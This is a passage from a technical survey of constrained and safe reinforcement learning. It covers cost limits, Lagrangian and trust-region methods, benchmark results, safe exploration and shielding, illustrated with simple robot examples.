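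Some limits apply at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot arm whose motors can be permanently damaged if the torque exceeds its maximum even once, and a drone that has to stay within an altitude corridor. A step limit does not cap the total harm, since an agent with a limit of 1 per step could still accumulate a cost of 100 in 100 steps. A limit on the total that must hold with certainty requires every possible run to stay within the budget.

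| Form of the limit | Example | Cup robot (cost 1 at 10%) | Burn robot (cost 10 at 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | At most 0.1 | 0.1, passes | 0.1, passes |
| Probability of any harm | At most 5% | 10%, fails | 1%, passes |
| Probability of a cost above 5 | At most 0.5% | 0%, passes | 1%, fails |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | At most 1.5 | 1, passes | 2, fails |
| Cost at every step | Never above 5 | 1 at worst, passes | 10 at worst, fails |
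| Total, with certainty | Never above 1 | 1 at worst, passes | 10 at worst, fails |

Wachi and colleagues observe that limits that must hold with certainty usually lead to more safety but less reward than limits on an average. If the parcel robot must never break a vase, it can only take the long route, and its return falls from 8 to 6. If the long route also carried even a tiny risk of breaking a vase, no policy would satisfy the constraint.

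Wachi and colleagues also prove when one form can replace another. A limit on expected visits to unsafe states is an expected-cost limit with a cost of 1 per visit. A chance constraint is harder to solve directly, but the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one, so a limit on that number guarantees the same limit on the probability. This substitute constraint may be far too strict. If every entry leads to ten steps in the unsafe region, a limit of 0.1 expected steps allows the agent to enter with a probability of only 0.01.

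### Keeping track during a run

Most of the stricter forms do not fit the linear program because they depend on individual runs, which the occupancy measure does not record. The agent can keep every run within a limit if it tracks its remaining budget. Without discounting, this is the original budget minus the costs so far. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no step costs more than the amount remaining. Wachi and colleagues use this to turn a limit on the total into a limit on each step, with a threshold that changes over the run. Adding the remaining budget to the state gives the agent the record of past costs it needs.

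Moghimi and Ávila Pires build on this idea to make utility-constrained MDPs practical. These models, which Kadota and colleagues introduced in 2006, limit the expected value of some function of the total cost, rather than the expected total cost itself. Moghimi and Ávila Pires use the amount by which a run's total cost exceeds the budget, which is zero if the run stays within it. This excess is never negative, so requiring its expected value to be zero means requiring runs to stay within the budget with probability one. In training, they allow a small tolerance.

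One experiment tested the agent on CarGoal1, a simulated driving task with a cost budget of 25, over five training runs, with 1,000 episodes for each run. With an ordinary limit on the mean, the agent's average cost was 24.4, just within the budget, but 36% of the episodes went over, at an average cost of 46. With the limit on the excess, 9% of the episodes went over, at an average cost of 31. The return fell only from 34.0 to 33.3.

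That comparison understates how much the extra safety reduces the return, because both agents had to learn to handle a range of budgets. A simpler agent, trained only for the budget of 25 with a limit on the mean, had a return of 36.7 and exceeded the budget in 29% of episodes. The stricter limit reduced the return by about 9% compared with that agent.

Another weakness of the standard budget is that it applies only at the start, so low costs early on can make up for high expected costs later. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected cost from each point onwards to stay below a limit for the current state, whatever has happened so far. Suppose the parcel robot's short route leads through a hallway just before the vase, with no way to turn back. The expected cost from the hallway is 0.2. If the limit there is 0.1, the robot is not allowed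 to enter the hallway, even though tossing a coin at the front door to choose a route keeps the overall average at 0.1.

Under these limits, memory can improve expected return, which never happens in a standard MDP or CMDP. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and then moves to a third, where it can take a risky action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost limit is 0 for the first room and 1 for the second. A memoryless agent can never take the risky action, so it gets a return of 0. An agent that remembers its starting room can take the action when it started in the second room, for an expected return of γ/2.

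They also prove that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, whereas a policy with memory is easier to find. Their method computes which pairs of expected reward and expected cost are achievable from each state. The agent stores one such pair as its current target, replaces it after each step with a target for the new state, and needs no other record of its history. The policy takes polynomial time to compute, comes as close to the best return as the designer chooses, and exceeds each limit by no more than a chosen tolerance.

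### Limits or exchange rates

The usual argument for constraints is that people find it easier to state a limit than an exchange rate. A limit of one broken vase in ten deliveries means the same thing in any house, whereas a penalty's effect depends on everything else in the model. With a penalty of 30 per vase, the parcel robot always takes the long route and breaks nothing. If a sturdier stand lowers the chance of breakage on the short route from 0.2 to 0.12, that route is worth 10 − 0.12 × 30 = 6.4, more than the long one, so the robot always takes it. The sturdier stand therefore raises the average number of broken vases from 0 to 0.12 per delivery. Under the budget of 0.1, the robot would take the short route five times out of six and stay within the limit.

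In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to find good penalties by trial and error. Their agent had to reach a goal in a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time. They then added requirements to stay out of lava and to avoid running out of energy, each 99% of the time. For each requirement they tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

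With the marker alone, all seven weights met the requirement, and many also gave good results on the main task. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a good policy that met both. With three, none of the 343 combinations produced a good policy that met them all, though a finer grid might have found one. Each new requirement multiplies the number of training runs by seven. A constrained algorithm also has to find the weights, but it does so within a single run.

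The main objection is that constraints only move the difficulty to writing the cost function and choosing the budget. A cost function can leave things out just as a reward can. For example, a robot whose cost function counts only broken vases may knock over the lamp next to them. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier project in which the researchers had to train an agent without constraints to learn what range of costs was normal before they could choose a budget.

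One way to make a constraint's budget easy to understand is to use a cost that is 1 when a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Dividing the expected total of this cost by the total occupancy gives the share of time that the agent spends on the behaviour. The budget is then a percentage, such as 1% of the time in lava. This works well for behaviour that a program can detect at each step, but it treats harms of different sizes as equal.

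Adding different harms together also brings back exchange rates. CarGoal2, a harder version of the driving task, combines entering hazardous areas, touching vases and setting them in motion into a single cost, so the designer has to decide how many touched vases equal one hazard. Giving each harm its own budget avoids that decision. With one budget for the sum, the agent earned a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each harm a separate budget of 15, it earned 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. The size of the gain is uncertain because they tried several combinations of budgets and singled this one out.

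A budget also leaves harm below the limit unpenalized. If a broken vase reduces the true return by 30, the half-and-half robot has a true return of 5, while a robot that never risks the vase gets 6. If the loss is 10, the half-and-half robot gets 7, while one that always takes the short route gets 8. A designer who knows how much a harm reduces the true return should include that loss in the reward.

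Constraints are most useful when the limit comes from outside the model, as with a motor's maximum torque or a legal altitude ceiling, because the quantity to measure and its maximum value are already set. If a household robot is asked to disturb the house as little as possible, neither is set, and the designer first has to decide what counts as a disturbance.

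## Solving a constrained problem and judging the result

Linear programming can solve a constrained MDP only if the problem is of moderate size and its transition probabilities are known. A walking robot whose policy is a neural network meets neither condition, so it has to learn the trade-off between reward and cost from experience. Most methods for this use a Lagrange multiplier to weight cost against reward, and adjust the multiplier during training.

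### A price that follows the cost

The Lagrangian method, also known as the primal-dual method, alternates between two updates. The agent first improves its policy π for the penalised reward R(s, a) − λ · c(s, a), using any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The method then measures the policy's expected cost and changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c(π) − d))

Kushwaha and colleagues explain that this update raises the Lagrange multiplier when the policy's cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget. The step size α determines how fast the multiplier changes.

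In the parcel robot example, the budget is 0.1 broken vases per delivery, the penalty λ starts at 0, and α = 60. We assume the robot always finds the best route for the current penalty. As before, the short route is worth 10 − 0.2λ and the long route is worth 6.

| Update | Price λ | Value of short route | Route chosen | Expected cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Short | 0.2 | 6 |
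| 2 | 6 | 8.8 | Short | 0.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.6 | Short | 0.2 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | 6.4 | Short | 0.2 | 24 |
| 5 | 24 | 5.2 | Long | 0 | 18 |
| 6 | 18 | 6.4 | Short | 0.2 | 24 |

From then on, the multiplier alternates between 18 and 24, and the robot switches routes at every update. Over a long run, the robot averages 0.1 broken vases and a return of 8, which is the optimum, but none of the individual policies has those values. A smaller step doesn't stop the switching. With α = 6, the robot takes the short route for the first 34 updates instead of the first 4, and the multiplier then alternates between 19.8 and 20.4.

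A neural network policy changes a little at each update instead of jumping between routes, so it oscillates more smoothly. The probability of the short route grows while the Lagrange multiplier is below 20, and the multiplier grows while that probability is above ½, so each overshoots before the other reverses it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the cost oscillated or overshot in most of their simulated robot tasks, and that the multiplier lagged the cost by about a quarter of a cycle.

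### Averaging and damping

One remedy is to keep every policy from training and pick one at random for each run. The standard convergence proofs apply to this mixture rather than to the last policy. In the parcel robot example, the mixture gives the right behaviour after training, but it doesn't prevent the robot from breaking vases during training. With large networks, it also requires storing many copies.

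The other remedy is to damp the oscillations. Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual Lagrange multiplier is a running total of past violations, which control engineers call integral control. They added a proportional term, which responds to the size of the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost even when it is still below the limit. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed the oscillations at each of four cost limits while keeping the return high. Raising the step size alone also removed them, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the return fell.

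A bonus for randomness has a similar effect. Suppose the parcel robot receives a bonus equal to the entropy of its policy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. Its best probability of taking the short route is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(4 − 0.2λ)).

The bonus makes the policy take the short route 60% of the time at a penalty of 18, instead of always, and 31% of the time at 24, instead of never. With the same α = 60, the penalty now rises from 0 through 5.8, 11.1, 15.4 and 18.0, and settles at 20 with p = ½. In larger problems the bonus also keeps the policy from reaching the best return, so it has to be small.

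*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) combines such a bonus with a slight decay of the weight on constraint violations. It proves that the last policy comes as close to the optimum as the designer chooses, for any number of constraints. The proof assumes that the algorithm can compute exact values. The number of updates grows with the tenth power of 1/error, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many updates.

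### What a zero duality gap promises

For any λ ≥ 0, the highest value of J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) is at least as high as the best feasible return, because the second term never lowers the value of a feasible policy. The lowest of these upper bounds may still exceed the best feasible return, and the difference is the duality gap. For the parcel robot, the bound is the larger of 10 − 0.1λ (short route) and 6 + 0.1λ (long route). It is lowest at λ = 20, where both equal 8. The best feasible return is also 8, so the gap is zero.

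Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero under two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must satisfy every constraint with slack (Slater's condition). The proof uses occupancy measures because the return is linear in them but not in the policy's action probabilities. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different budgets gives the occupancy measure of a real policy, whose return and cost are weighted averages of theirs. The curve of best return against budget therefore never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points, and a standard theorem then rules out a duality gap.

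The strictly safe policy also puts an upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of budget used. The parcel robot's long route leaves 0.1 of the budget unused and earns 2 less than the optimum, so the correct multiplier cannot exceed 2/0.1 = 20. If the safest policy left only 0.001 unused, the bound would be 2,000. A rule that no run may ever exceed its budget leaves no slack, so the multiplier could rise but never fall. This is one reason Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance in their rule.

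The theorem is about the best attainable value, but a designer needs a policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that the theorem makes constrained learning look no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning plus a search for the right Lagrange multiplier. However, even with the correct multiplier of 20, the parcel robot's best responses include policies that exceed the budget.

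A neural network adds two more difficulties. Paternain and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best penalised return for every penalty weight, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. They also need a network that can approximate any policy. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the gap is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). They acknowledge that most networks in use cannot do this, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot represent a policy that steers a robot left of an obstacle half the time and right of it half the time, because the mean of those two directions leads straight into the obstacle.

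The paper's own test on a small grid shows both effects. An agent has to reach a goal across one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each penalty weight, the gap effectively vanished. With a single learning step per weight, it shrank more slowly. When the policy had to treat all cells in a block alike, the gap grew with the size of the blocks, and with the largest blocks the agent failed to learn the task.

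The zero gap also depends on judging every policy under the same fixed transition probabilities, whether or not the agent knows them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the designer allows for a range of transition probabilities and judges each policy by its worst case in that range. The gap disappears when the range is narrowed to a single set of probabilities.

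### Limiting each update

Under the Lagrangian method, intermediate policies may exceed the budget by any amount. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy during training close to the budget. CPO computes its multipliers from scratch at each update instead of gradually adjusting the previous ones.

CPO first runs the current policy and uses the recorded data to estimate each action's cost advantage, which is how much more cost the action leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. It then predicts a candidate policy's cost by averaging these advantages over the states that the current policy visits. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such predictions as first-order approximations, which match the true value and its slope at the current policy but become less accurate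 for policies further from it. CPO therefore searches only a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ. Within that region, it picks the policy with the best predicted return among those whose predicted cost stays within the budget.

The prediction can be wrong because a new policy visits different states. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

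J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound tightens as the trust region shrinks, but for long tasks it is very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing.

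The bound also applies to an exact update, which requires too much computation for a large network. The practical algorithm uses linear approximations of the return and cost and a quadratic approximation of the trust region, all estimated from a limited number of runs. A line search then shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the limit. If no policy in the region appears feasible, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces cost. As a further safety margin, Achiam and colleagues increase the cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

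"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. In the simplest environments, CPO's cost followed the limit almost exactly. A Lagrangian method usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training, but its cost spiked in one task when a four-legged robot learned to run. Fixed penalties did worse on that task. With a penalty weight of 1 the robot incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Most of these results include a safety margin in the cost, because CPO controls that combined quantity. In a separate comparison of the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit even without the margin.

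Later trust-region methods change the shape of the region. Milosevic and colleagues introduced one of these, C-TRPO, in 2025. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO as measuring the distance between policies in a way that accounts for the constraint, which makes updates near the limit cautious but stable. If the policy becomes unsafe, C-TRPO switches to reducing cost alone.

### Benchmark results

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym at OpenAI to compare such algorithms on equal terms. According to Packt Hub, the suite has 18 environments, plus 9 for debugging task performance separately from safety. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. A typical task lasts 1,000 steps, during which a robot crosses an open floor to a goal that moves to a new random place each time the robot reaches it. Hazards lie at random positions, often on the direct path, and touching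 them adds to the cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot.

Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better on this suite, so CPO's theoretical bound had not given it an advantage in practice. Joshua Achiam, CPO's lead author, co-wrote both papers.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite that researchers now often use, with a standard cost limit of 25 per episode. For its driving task CarGoal1, Moghimi and Ávila Pires give the best earlier results they know of. RCEPETS plans with a learned model of the environment. The best agent without a model combines TRPO, an unconstrained trust-region method, with a rule that ends an episode as soon as the agent violates the constraint. The other three rows show Moghimi and Ávila Pires's own agents from 2026.

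| Agent on CarGoal1 | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with early termination | 22.09 | Within 25 | Not given |
| RCEPETS | 29.08 | Within 25 | Not given |
| Lagrangian agent, limit on the mean | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Limit on the excess, trained for many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |
| Limit on the excess, trained for 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

The plain Lagrangian agent has the highest return of the five, so the gain over earlier work cannot come from a new kind of constraint. It more likely comes from a stronger learning algorithm, which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. The agent with a limit on the excess, trained only for a budget of 25, still has a higher return than both earlier agents and exceeds the budget in fewer than 1% of episodes.

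Some tasks in the suite don't test the trade-off between reward and harm. In most of the tasks that limit a robot's speed, changing the budget hardly changed the return, and in two of them the 2026 agent beat its rivals while causing almost no harm. An algorithm can do well on these tasks without being good at balancing the two.

These benchmarks also don't show how much return a safe agent has given up, because nobody knows their constrained optimum. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, measured this loss on an emergency-braking problem whose optimum they could compute. Their method removes the parts of the reward and safety updates that conflict. It braked safely from every starting state they tested, and its performance averaged 1.05% from the optimum. The other constrained methods were further from the optimum or failed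 to stay safe. The braking problem is far simpler than controlling a walking robot.

### Harm that a good score can hide

An agent that stays within its cost limit may still do harm often. In the four-legged robot task, Stooke and colleagues used limits of up to 200 for episodes of 1,000 steps. If each step in contact with a hazard costs 1, a robot could touch hazards for a fifth of every episode and stay within the limit. The limit of 25 on CarGoal1 is also looser than the task requires, since an agent with a mean cost of 2.9 earned more reward than the best earlier method. Even a limit of zero doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid harm. On the harder CarGoal2, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each of three types of harm its own limit. When they set all three to zero, the agent still had an average cost of 4.3 and earned almost no reward.

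The scores on CarGoal1 come from 1,000 test episodes per training run and don't count harm done during training. Suppose each price update for the parcel robot takes 1,000 deliveries. The robot breaks about 800 vases before it first tries the long route with α = 60, and about 6,800 with α = 6, even though the finished mixtures are nearly identical. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced the suite as a way to measure whether agents respect constraints while training. Stooke and colleagues measure this by adding up the amounts by which the cost exceeds the limit over all updates, with no credit for updates that stay below it.

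Without that last rule, safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. Theorists judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the total by which its policies fall short of the best feasible policy over K training episodes. If the regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall goes to zero. Most proofs for Lagrangian methods use a weak form of regret that adds positive and negative terms together. The switching parcel robot alternates between a policy that exceeds the budget by 0.1 and returns 2 more than the optimum, and one that stays 0.1 under budget and returns 2 less. Its weak regret therefore stays near zero for both reward and cost, although half its policies break twice as many vases as the budget allows.

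Strong regret adds up the shortfalls in return or safety without letting better episodes offset them. For the same robot, the regret for cost keeps growing by 0.1 every second episode, and the regret for reward grows by 2 in each episode in between. Müller and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it, while their damped version settled. Changing the standard algorithm's learning rate changed the speed of its oscillations but not their size.

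They also proved that their algorithm's strong regret grows no faster than K^0.93, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. This was the first such bound for an efficient primal-dual method in an unknown environment, and it implies that the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size goes to zero. At the guaranteed rate, halving that share takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. The algorithm did better in the simulation, but only with settings chosen by experiment. With the settings from the proof, it needs many episodes before it shows any benefit.

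*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already presented an algorithm with a faster rate, a strong regret of order √K, but it needs far more computation. At that rate, running four times as many episodes halves the average regret per episode. Methods based on linear programming achieve the same rate and are just as hard to scale up. The 2024 paper leaves open whether an efficient primal-dual method can reach √K, and whether its own result extends from tables of states to neural networks.

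Hao and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee. When the reward and safety updates conflict, each of their combined updates both increases the return and reduces a measure of future risk. The policy also enters a chosen low-risk region after a bounded number of updates and stays there. The proof requires exact gradients and a sufficiently small step size, but a real agent has to estimate its gradients from samples.

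None of these bounds covers every episode. As the 2024 paper explains, an agent that starts out knowing nothing about the costs and transitions cannot tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. Ruling out violations from the first episode onward therefore requires a further assumption about the environment.

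## Keeping the agent safe while it learns

Safe exploration means keeping to safety limits during learning as well as afterwards. An agent that learns what is dangerous by trying it does harm in the process. The agents on the gridworld island lost robots this way, and the parcel robot broke vases while its Lagrange multiplier was still rising.

Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee safety from the first step. Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors. In one house the left door opens onto a steep staircase, and in another house the right door does. Before its first move the robot has the same information in both houses, so it follows the same policy in both. If it goes left with probability q, it falls with probability q in the first house and 1 − q in the second, so in at least one house it falls with probability at least ½. Trying something else first helps only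 if that is safe and reveals something about the doors. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) makes both points about environments in general, calling safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts somewhere safe, and impossible if the safety of one state may be unrelated to the safety of similar states.

### What the designer has to know

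Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, compare safe-learning methods by what the designer has to supply before learning starts. The same question separates the main approaches to safe exploration:

| What the designer supplies | What happens during learning | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| A backup controller that restores safety | The backup takes over when the risk is high | Every step, if the backup always works |
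| A policy or dataset that avoids unsafe states | The agent stays close to that behaviour | Every step, if the behaviour really is safe |
| The possible transition functions and their probabilities | The agent goes only where it can probably get back | The probability of returning to the start |
| A safe starting region and a limit on how fast safety changes | The agent moves to states near those it has measured | Every state the agent visits |
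| A simplified model of all that the environment can do | A shield blocks dangerous actions | Every step, if the model leaves nothing out |
| A policy that stays within the budget | The agent improves it without crossing the limit | The expected cost of every policy in training |

The first two approaches require someone to build the backup or collect the data, which is most of the work. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) starts with a base policy that is known and acceptable, such as an existing controller with some randomness added. The new policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's estimated return. Actions that the base policy never takes keep probability zero, so the agent can improve on the base policy without trying them.

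Lim and colleagues describe the safety of the base policy as mainly a conceptual assumption. A network that imitates a safe dataset can still assign some probability to actions that lead outside that dataset, and the practical version of the method allows a small chance of unsafe states.

### Being able to return

Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. Few physical systems are like this; a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore define safety as the ability to return. They compare a safe agent to a skier who avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift.

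The designer chooses a home state s₀ and a safety level δ, and supplies a probability distribution over possible transition functions, which the agent updates as it observes more. The agent follows an outbound policy until a random recall time T, then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy exists for which

Pr(the agent reaches s₀ after time T) ≥ δ.

This probability covers both the randomness of the environment and the uncertainty about which transition function is the true one.

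A simpler definition of safety, such as a list of safe states and actions, fails because risk builds up with repetition. If a robot has a 5% chance of a disabling fall each time it uses a staircase, one use meets a safety level of 0.9, but the probability that the robot survives twenty uses is only 0.36.

The definition requires a single return policy for all possible environments. Having a way back in each environment is not enough, because it may be on the left in one and on the right in another, and a robot that cannot tell the two apart may choose wrongly.

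Averaging the possible environments also gives the wrong answer. Suppose a door behind the robot either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average environment the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home, but its real chance is ½.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they replace the definition with a stricter one that is easier to check. It uses the average environment but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every step. If a move either always works or never works, and the probability that it works is q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q). For the door, q = ½, so the penalty is ½. The bound v on the chance of getting home then satisfies v = −½ + ½ · 1 + ½ · v, so v = 0. The true chance of failure is ½, but the method estimates it as 1, which is twice as high. Moldovan and Abbeel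 observed the same factor of two in their grid experiments.

Solving an ordinary MDP gives the best policy for returning home and a lower bound on the chance of getting there from each state. Solving a CMDP then gives the best exploration policy whose average bound is at least δ. The agent repeats both steps after each new observation.

In a simulation of a Mars rover on a 2 km by 1 km area, the safety requirement improved exploration. The measure was the reduction in entropy, or uncertainty, of the rover's height map after 15,000 steps. Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and the reduction was 3,214. It was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. A constraint based on the average environment did as badly as no constraint, even at 0.98. Safe exploration at 0.98 needed about 6 seconds of planning per step, compared with 1.6 seconds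 for unsafe exploration.

This definition protects things besides the robot only if the state records them. If the state records only the robot's position, a robot that breaks a vase and drives home counts as safe. If the state also records the vase, the robot can never return to its home state after breaking it, so the definition counts the breakage as a failure. But the definition also counts every other irreversible change in the state as a failure, including the delivery of the parcel.

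### Expanding a known safe set

Turchetta and colleagues require every state on the way to be safe, and not only the return to be possible. Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), which must be at least a threshold h. The transitions are deterministic and the designer knows them. The designer also knows a few safe starting states and a constant L, the most that safety can change per unit of distance. (Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.) If g(s′) is at least l, a state s at distance d(s, s′) must be safe whenever

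l − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose a robot starts in cell 3 of a row of nine cells, with neighbours one unit apart, h = 0 and L = 1. The robot learns the exact value of each cell it visits.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Round of certification | Never | 1 | Start | 1 | 2 | 2 | Never | Never | Never |

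Cell 3 has a value of 1.5, so cells 2 and 4 must have values of at least 0.5. Round 1 therefore certifies both, and the robot visits them. It finds a value of 2.2 at cell 4, so cell 5 must have at least 1.2 and cell 6 at least 0.2. It finds only 0.8 at cell 2, which gives cell 1 a lower bound of −0.2. Round 2 therefore adds cells 5 and 6 but not cell 1. The values of cells 5 and 6, 1.4 and 0.6, give cell 7 lower bounds of only −0.6 and −0.4, so round 3 adds nothing and the expansion ends with cells 2 to 6.

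The robot never enters cell 8, the only unsafe one, but it also never enters cells 1, 7 and 9, which are safe. Cells 1 and 7 are too close to the threshold for the rule to certify them from a whole cell away. A finer grid would help with cell 7. If safety falls evenly from 0.6 to 0.2 between cells 6 and 7 and the robot can stop every quarter of a cell, the rule can certify each stop from the one before, and the robot reaches cell 7.

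The algorithm, SafeMDP, takes noisy measurements, so it uses a lower estimate instead of the exact value. It calculates this from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives every state an estimate and a margin of error. With a margin of 0.3 in the example, the lower estimate for cell 4 is 1.9. The guaranteed value for cell 6 is then only 1.9 − 2 = −0.1, so the robot has to visit cell 5 first or measure cell 4 again. SafeMDP also requires a path to each new state and a path back, both through certified states. It measures the state with the widest margin among those where a good result could certify new states.

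Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. With the same probability, it needs only a finite number of measurements to certify as safe every state that any algorithm could certify from the same start at the chosen accuracy.

In a test on a 120 m by 70 m area of Mars, where a rover must not climb slopes steeper than 30°, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored whether it could get back soon had no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored slopes drove into a crater and then attempted an unsafe climb, and a random explorer also attempted one. The theorem does not cover this test because the test used a fixed, narrower margin of error, meant to ensure safety in each round rather than in all rounds together. The smoothness settings also had to be tuned to get both safety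 and useful exploration.

Gaussian processes are slow because the computing time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores a few running sums for each state and updates only those near the latest measurement, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has. The algorithm needs the same kind of prior knowledge as SafeMDP: known transitions, a safe starting set and a known L. Every visited state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

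Averaging over neighbours introduces an error of up to L times the averaging radius, which more data cannot remove. This error limits the second guarantee, which is about the return. With the settings from the experiments (L = 0.08, a radius of 1 and γ = 0.99), the guarantee still holds if the final policy's return is 16 or slightly more below that of the best safe policy. The highest possible return is 100 if the reward is at most 1 per step.

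On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, against 10.73 seconds for an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes. It entered no unsafe states and the earlier method entered one, a difference too small to rank them on safety. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states for CoLSafe-MDP, against 674 for the earlier method, but 1,979 cannot be right as reported because the grid has only 1,600 cells. The gain in speed does not depend on that count. The drawback is that the agent needs more steps to expand its safe set.

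### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield blocks actions that a model of the environment shows to be unsafe. It works with any learning algorithm because it needs only the agent's observations and proposed actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts, using two descriptions that the designer writes.

The safety rule is a formula in temporal logic, such as "the tank never overflows". The abstraction is a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. It must include everything the real environment can do, but it may leave out the reward and the exact probabilities.

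The computation treats the two descriptions as a game. At each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in this region. The shield has to look ahead because some violations become unavoidable before they happen. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

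Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can add 6 litres before it can close again, and the abstraction treats any level above 99 litres as an overflow risk, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres before it can reopen, and the level must not fall below 1 litre, so the shield doesn't let the valve close until the level reaches 4 litres. Between these limits, the agent can learn which levels save the most energy.

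A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacing unsafe choices also works for a finished policy that can't be retrained. But with this approach the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Either kind of shield blocks as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could cause a violation of the rule after that action, whatever the agent did next. The shield ignores how likely this is, so it blocks the action even if the chance is one in a million.

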